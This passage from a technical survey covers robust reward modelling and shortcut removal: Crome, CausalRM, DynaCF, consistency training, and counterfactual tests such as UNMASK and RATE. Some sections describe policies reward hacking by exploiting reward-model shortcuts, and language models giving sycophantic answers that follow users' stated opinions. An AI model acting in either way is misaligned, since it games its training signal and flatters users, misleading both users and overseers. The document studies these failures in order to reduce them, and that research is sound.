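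Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed qualities, that the language model can identify them, and that it can change one while altering little else. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof requires perfect counterfactuals and assumes that changing a genuine quality never changes a spurious feature. Crome uses ties to deal with length that varies with clarity, which implies that changing a genuine quality often does change a spurious feature.

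Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. With Gemma-2-9B and the Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy was 79.1% for ordinary training, 83.5% for RRM (an earlier method that adds comparisons independent of the question) and 85.5% for Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), but it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

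reWordBench tests for shortcuts more directly by applying 23 changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that compares the two responses directly did better than the baselines on 21 of the 23. Every version trained with ties also beat one trained only on the quality rewrites, so the ties evidently help.

### Splitting the representation

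Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a list of either shortcuts or genuine qualities. In their method, CausalRM, a language model first turns the prompt and response into a vector h. An encoder splits h into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the reward depends only on the causal part. Training minimises

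preference loss + λ₁K_c + λ₂R + λ₃K_n − λ₄A.

K_c and K_n limit how much information each part carries. R is the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, and penalizing it stops the encoder from simply discarding information. A is the loss of an adversary that predicts from the non-causal part which response people preferred. As in the adversarial training described earlier, the encoder is trained to make A large, to remove information about preferences from the non-causal part.

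This objective can't ensure that the causal and non-causal parts match their names. A shortcut such as length predicts the preferred response in the training data, so the preference loss draws it into the causal part and the adversarial term drives it out of the non-causal part. Only K_c counteracts this, by making the model drop information that reduces the loss by less than the penalty it adds, but this affects any weak predictor, whether spurious or genuine.

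CausalRM was nevertheless robust to an artificial shortcut. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The table shows accuracy on dialogue data from the same source as the training set.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Change from training without the added phrase |
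|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

InfoRM is an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split the representation. It avoided most of the ordinary model's loss of accuracy, which suggests that the limit on information accounts for much of CausalRM's robustness.

### Reweighting by counterfactual sensitivity

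*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual examples to weight each preference pair. It applies rules to rewrite the preferred response with neutral formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases, and uses simple checks to reject rewrites that stray too far from the original. Rewrites of mathematics and code must also preserve elements such as numbers.

Let m be the margin for a pair, and mₖ the margin when the k-th of K rewrites replaces the preferred response. The sensitivity score is

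s = (1/K) Σ |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of rewrites with mₖ < 0),

where μ sets the extra charge for rewrites that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is

w = max(w_min, 1 − γs),

and the experiments used γ = 1 and w_min = 0.1. Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.5, and two rewrites change it to 0.3 and −0.3. The average change is 0.5, and half the rewrites reverse the preference. With μ = 0.4, s is 0.7 and the weight is 0.3. A pair whose margin doesn't change keeps its full weight, and so does a pair for which the rules produce no valid rewrite.

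DynaCF therefore down-weights examples rather than penalising the effect of style. Training must treat the weight w as a constant. If the gradient also passed through w, the model could lower its loss by becoming more sensitive to style, since that reduces w.

The difference between DynaCF and a pair penalty matters most when the association is complete. Suppose every preferred response has bullet points, no rejected response does, and removing them lowers every margin by 0.5 without reversing any. DynaCF lowers every weight to 0.5, so the balance between examples stays the same and the model goes on learning the shortcut. A pair penalty on the same rewrites would push the bonus for bullet points towards zero. DynaCF can help when some pairs break the association. A plain preferred response hardly changes when the rules neutralise its style, so it keeps nearly all its weight and counts for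 more in training. This resembles the reweighting described earlier but doesn't require recording Z.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's Hard split, style tends to favour the worse response. DynaCF raised accuracy on that split from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. The smaller model's accuracy on the Easy split barely changed (91.3% and 91.1%).

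The timing of the scores proved decisive, as tests with the smaller model show.

| When the program computes sensitivity | Hard split | All of RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Throughout training (full DynaCF) | 50.0% | 73.1% |

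Reweighting examples with scores computed before training gave worse results than not reweighting them. Liu and colleagues explain that a model has not picked up its shortcuts before it learns to judge responses, so its scores at that point identify the wrong examples. Even scores computed after the warm-up soon go out of date.

### What each method must know about the shortcut

| Method | What someone must supply | What can escape it |
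|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty | The name of the shortcut and its value for every response | Any shortcut not named |
| Crome | A language model that can list and edit the qualities that deserve reward | Shortcuts that matter only in relevant answers |
| CausalRM | Nothing about particular shortcuts | Shortcuts that predict preferences strongly |
| DynaCF | Rules that neutralise surface features | Features the rules don't change, and shortcuts in rejected responses |

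Methods that require less knowledge of the shortcut rely more on other assumptions. Crome relies on a language model's judgement of quality, and CausalRM relies on the assumption that shortcuts are weaker or more redundant predictors than genuine quality. For a known and easily measured shortcut such as length, the independence penalty imposes the clearest requirement on the model, but it is also the most likely to suppress useful detail.

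Another way to find unknown shortcuts is to use the reward model's own scores to guide the search. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate responses with a well-behaved policy, choosing from its likely next words those that the reward model scores lowest. The result should be a good response with a wrongly low score. A policy trained on reversed preferences similarly produces bad responses with high scores. Adding these failures to the training data made reward models more robust, on average, to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. The method needs no list of shortcuts, but it assumes that each policy's responses are good or bad as intended.

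### Whether better scores mean less exploitation

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training produces new responses and shifts towards those that score well. The four methods differ in how far their tests went beyond fixed responses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* and CausalRM used their reward models to train policies. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 44.8% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's choice on 21.9%. Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF only on benchmarks.

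Best-of-N selection is a much less demanding test of a reward model than training a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' scores on their benchmark and the quality of the responses the models selected from 16 candidates. They then used 17 reward models to train policies by PPO. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

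The relation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement looks no stronger in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, which could rely on the same shortcuts, but a GPT judge gave similar trends.

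Their theory helps explain the weak correlation. In a simplified setting, policy training raises a response's log-score at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44, and the mediocre response's log-score grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's (0.3 × 1.24 compared with 0.01 × 1.44). Training can stall at the mediocre response for a long time, so a reward model that mistakenly gave that response a low reward would help.

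By the same reasoning, a wrong reward does little harm over a limited period of training if the policy almost never produces the response, or if the reward is below the policy's average. An undeserved bonus for a style the policy already uses often is much more dangerous. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues propose a measure that ignores errors in which the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

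A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with them (r = 0.37). A score that required both a correct verdict and a sound rationale predicted policy quality better.

CausalRM's mathematics experiment shows that a small difference in accuracy can be misleading. The problems have known final answers, so the experiment can test the policy without relying on a reward model or judge.

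| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the ordinary reward model on preference pairs, but the policy trained on it was about 20 points worse. InfoRM's predicted rewards diverged sharply from the policy's true accuracy during training, the typical sign of reward hacking. With CausalRM, predicted rewards and true accuracy moved together. This is the best evidence that any of the four methods reduces exploitation, although CausalRM's lead over GoalRM, an earlier method that learns representations of the goal, was only 1.5 points.

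Current reward models have plenty of weaknesses to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) paired good responses with versions altered to exploit typical ones and tested eight open reward models. On average, they preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs. One model preferred it in only 21% of the pairs that tested the removal of hedges. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration.

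### Training the policy to ignore the user's opinion

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy to be invariant. Consistency training does this for sycophancy. It uses a "clean" prompt, such as a factual question, and a "wrapped" version that adds the user's opinion, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The two prompts form a counterfactual pair in which Z is the user's stated opinion.

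Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, records the model's response y to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt, with the loss −log P(y | wrapped prompt). Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, at the positions after the added text. Both methods use the response or activations on the clean prompt as a fixed target, so the loss adjusts only those on the wrapped prompt.

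To check that matching activations could work, Irpan and colleagues copied them from the clean prompt into the wrapped one without any training. Gemma 2 2B then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with BCT or ACT reduced sycophancy about equally across several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The model generates its own targets, so the training data don't go out of date, whereas using responses from an older model gave worse results.

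Most tests of consistency training use only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether training also makes models less likely to follow right ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four methods: BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and one that uses reinforcement learning to make the suggested answer equally common with and without the suggestion. They then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a suggestion, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. After training, right suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

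A counterfactually invariant model gives the same answer with and without a hint, so it can't benefit from a good hint. Whether this is a loss depends on how often users are right. In the training data, about 80% of the suggestions were wrong. But if users are usually right about the questions they raise, their opinion is evidence, much like the "8/10" in an ambiguous film review. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT targets that took account of whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly made the model less resistant to wrong suggestions without making it selective about which ones to follow.

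The training suggestions all came before the question, and the training also generalised poorly to other positions in the prompt. For suggestions that had been equally influential before training, ACT on Llama-3.1-8B removed 82% of the harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. The model also still used the internal mechanism that carries a suggestion to the answer. Resetting a few attention heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

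Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, and the models became more sycophantic.

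## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

A penalty that has fallen to zero shows only that the model meets its target on the training pairs. To learn whether the model still relies on the feature Z, a developer has to change Z in new inputs and measure how much the output changes.

### A test procedure

1. Take held-out inputs, including some where Z and the label break their usual association.
2. Change Z in each input with a different editor from the one used in training. Otherwise a model can pass by ignoring the training editor's habits.
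3. Read a sample of the edits to confirm that Z changed and the correct label did not.
4. Make a control edit of each input, such as a paraphrase that changes about as many words but leaves Z alone.
5. Run the model on every version. For each pair, compute d = f(X(1)) − f(X(0)), and report the mean and standard deviation of d. Also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's decision changes.
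6. Test whether the mean of d differs from the target, and whether changing Z moves the output more than the control edit does.
7. Measure accuracy in every group formed by label and feature value.

The first test in step 6 uses the paired t-statistic, (mean of d − target)/(s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of pairs. If the target is 0, the mean of d is 0.03 and s is 0.15, then t is 2 with 100 pairs, which is roughly the usual threshold for significance, but only 1 with 25 pairs.

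A result that isn't significant may reflect a small sample, so the report should include an interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives one for its test of whether length explains why two language-model judges score some texts differently. Shortening the texts changed the gap between the judges by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. The data therefore rule out effects much larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones.

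### What each measure misses

Four invented models show how the measures can disagree about the effect of adding a badge to a review.

| Response to the badge | Mean change | Standard deviation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output rises from 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Half rise from 0.4 to 0.6, half fall from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Every output rises from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 | 100% |
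| One in 20 rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the rest stay the same | 0.04 | 0.17 | 5% |

The flip rate does not detect the first model's response and overstates the third's. The mean does not detect the second model's response at all, and it makes the fourth's look mild even though it is drastic for a few reviews.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a real case like the first row. They swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked the language model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies that the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases.

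Flip rates also miss shortcuts when other shortcuts support the same decision. Suppose a linear score adds 2 for the genuine feature and 1.5 for each of two shortcuts. When all three point to the right label, the score is 5. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 2, which leaves the decision unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −1, which changes the decision. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. A test based on flips detected none of them in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the logit detected all eight.

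### Why the test needs control edits

Language models can change their answers after almost any change of wording, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference wasn't significant.

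A control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. On one clinical question, paraphrases flipped the model's answer 6% of the time when 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) were altered, and 14% of the time when 60% were. Yang and colleagues repeated a published study of how clinical models respond to gender and writing style, using matched paraphrases as controls. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender.

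That study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning also makes the comparison too strict. But the method can detect a large effect. When a small model was asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed its answer 87% of the time.

Image tests also need controls. Alavi first compared suspected shortcuts with simple pixel changes. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits (such as replacing a background with another of the same type) as shortcuts. When Alavi used placebos as the comparison instead, the test confirmed none.

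### Why group accuracy and sensitivity can disagree

A model can be more accurate than another in every group and still rely more on the shortcut, because accuracy doesn't measure sensitivity, which is how much outputs change when the shortcut changes. Suppose one model ignores the badge and classifies 70% of reviews correctly in every group. A second classifies 80% correctly whatever the badge and follows the badge on the rest. Its accuracy is higher in every group, at 100% where the badge matches the label and 80% where it doesn't. But its flip rate is 20%, compared with zero for the first model. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern on tweets, where the method with the best average group accuracy relied on race more than ordinary training did.

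The reverse also happens. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retrained BERT on groups of MNLI examples balanced for several shortcuts. The table compares the accuracy of two versions of this method in the usual six groups formed by label and negation.

| Training | Fall in average response to the shortcuts | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 62.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 62.3% | 37.9% |
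| Retraining the whole network | 61.9% | 68.6% |

The two versions reduced sensitivity almost equally, but one raised worst-group accuracy and the other lowered it. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the last layer alone can't correct for patterns spread across all three labels. Less confident outputs could also explain part of the fall in sensitivity, since such outputs tend to change less when the input changes. The worst group contained only 87 examples, but a drop of 24 points is too large for the small sample to explain.

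Removing one shortcut can also lower accuracy in a group where another shortcut misleads the model. Suppose a model scores a photograph by adding 1 for the bird, 2 for the background and 1.5 for a watermark, and subtracts instead when a feature points to the wrong label. If only the watermark does, the score is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the model is right. Once training removes the background's influence, the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong, although its response to the watermark hasn't changed.

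Alavi observed this on photographs of birds. Training the model not to rely on the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4%, and training against both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. A tester should therefore report accuracy for every combination of known shortcuts. Even then, as *BiasFlow* (2026) points out, worst-group accuracy covers only groups that someone defined in advance.

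### From association to use

UNMASK looks for shortcuts that nobody has named and then tests whether a trained model uses them. On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava ran it in six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. From 5,000 examples, it proposed 625 patterns.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
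3. A program tests every rule for association with each label on 70% of the examples, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the other 30%. In both parts, the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The program then keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.
4. It checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
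5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
6. The program subtracts the model's original probability for the associated label from its probability after the edit. The model counts as using the pattern if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

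According to this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. All three training runs led to the same conclusions about each pattern. The table shows four patterns, with changes in percentage points averaged over the three runs and t-statistics from one run.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change for BERT | t for BERT | t for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words overlap (entailment) | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | −4.5 | −4.2 |
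| Negation in hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| "Is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

The last pattern has the strongest association with its label, yet it failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. But the pattern had only 27 pairs, and its average change for BERT was larger than that of two patterns that passed. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. About 120 pairs would give an 80% chance at the threshold of 0.01, so it is better to leave open whether the models use this pattern.

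The three patterns that only BERT used are stronger evidence. Both models learned from the same data and were given the same edited pairs, but removing these patterns lowered BERT's probabilities by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. The association in the data was the same for both models, so it can't have determined whether a model used the pattern.

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly associated with the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test 5 patterns on SST-2 and 8 on IMDB, and BERT used none of them by this standard. Removing them changed its probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

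So an association in the data doesn't show that the model uses it. But this result doesn't show that BERT ignores "terrible", because each edit preserved the review's sentiment. Other words still conveyed it, so the model could lose one cue without changing its output, as with the redundant shortcuts above. The result also comes from a single training run.

The edits used in the MNLI test often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each. In an example about temples in Nepal, one rewrite removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test on online comments, removing one pattern at a time, and the interjection pattern failed this test for BERT.

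The procedure has no paraphrase control either. Its pairs start from training examples with the associated label. The model is probably already confident in that label, so almost any change to the text would lower the label's probability. RoBERTa responded only slightly to three of the patterns, so this probably doesn't explain BERT's response to them. It could still explain the results for the patterns that lowered both models' probabilities.

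### Correcting for faulty edits

A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 accepted MNLI edits kept the correct label. The other five were borderline; one, for example, changed "never" to "rarely". If a model rightly lowered its probability by 50 points on a tenth of the pairs, its average probability would fall by 5 points even if it used no shortcut.

An audit can limit this uncertainty. Let F be the flip rate on accepted edits, and δ the share of those edits that are faulty because they changed the correct label. If no faulty edit caused a flip, the flip rate on valid edits is F/(1 − δ), which Alavi uses as an upper limit. If every faulty edit caused a flip, it is (F − δ)/(1 − δ). With F = 12% and δ = 10%, the flip rate on valid edits is therefore between 2% and 13%. The audit must also be large enough, since finding no faults in 50 edits shows only that δ is probably below 6%.

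An edit can also preserve the label but fail to change Z. When Alavi used automatic tools to replace image backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits produced the opposite type of background. If only 14% of edits work and the failed ones never flip the prediction, a measured flip rate of 2% means that about 14% of the successful edits flipped it. UNMASK avoids this problem because its rules can confirm that the pattern is gone, but few features outside text are as easy to check.

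### Rewriting twice

Even an edit that changes Z and keeps the label can leave traces such as corrected spelling. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the double-rewriting method described earlier, removes their average effect by comparing two rewritten texts. Let Re(X, z) be the rewrite of X that sets Z to z. For each response, Reber and colleagues compute:

- f(Re(Re(X, 0), 1)) − f(Re(X, 0)) if the response has the feature
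- f(Re(X, 1)) − f(Re(Re(X, 1), 0)) if it does not

The average of the first quantity estimates the learned effect among responses that have the feature, and the average of the second estimates it among those that don't. These can differ, so both are worth reporting. Their average, weighted by group size, estimates the overall learned effect.

With some rewriters, the side changes may depend on the direction of the edit. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language-model judge rated ordinary rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. The scores don't show what went wrong in the removals, but unintended changes that are more common in one direction would not cancel out. A more careful rewriting method in the same paper scored 9.6 and 9.3, so better instructions can reduce the imbalance.

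Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on a sentiment classifier, for which length should hardly matter. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As they strengthened this correlation, the difference in average score between long and short reviews grew and the estimate from single rewrites became more negative, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

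For several leading reward models, a simple comparison of long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Much of the apparent preference for length may therefore come from the responses used in the evaluation. One of the models was built to reduce several biases, including length bias. RATE suggests that it improved less than the simple comparison implied, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

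RATE has limits as a test of a trained model, partly because some texts don't clearly have the feature. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment and then change it back, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". The traces also cancel only on average, so they still widen the spread of d and can cause flips in individual pairs. To estimate the size of this effect, a tester can put the same input through two separate double rewrites that end at the same value of Z. Any difference between the two outputs comes from the rewriting.

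### Diagnosing a failed test

No single measure identifies the cause of a problem, but combinations of symptoms narrow it down. The hardest problem to detect is reliance that has moved to a correlated feature. If every badge comes with a gold border, a model trained to ignore only the badge can use the border instead and still pass every test on the badge. This shift shows up as a stronger response to the border after training than before. In the watermark example, by contrast, the model lost accuracy while its response to the second shortcut stayed the same.

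| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity to Z and low accuracy in every group | The penalty is too strong and has suppressed useful features | Make edits that change the correct label, and see whether the output follows |
| Low sensitivity only on pairs from the training editor | The model has learned to ignore that editor's particular changes | Have another editor make the same change to the same inputs |
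| Mean change near zero but a wide spread | Opposite responses in different contexts, or noise from the edits | Compare the spread with that of matched control edits |
| Low sensitivity to Z, but low accuracy where a correlated feature misleads | Reliance has moved to that feature | Change that feature, and compare the change in the logit with and without the penalty |
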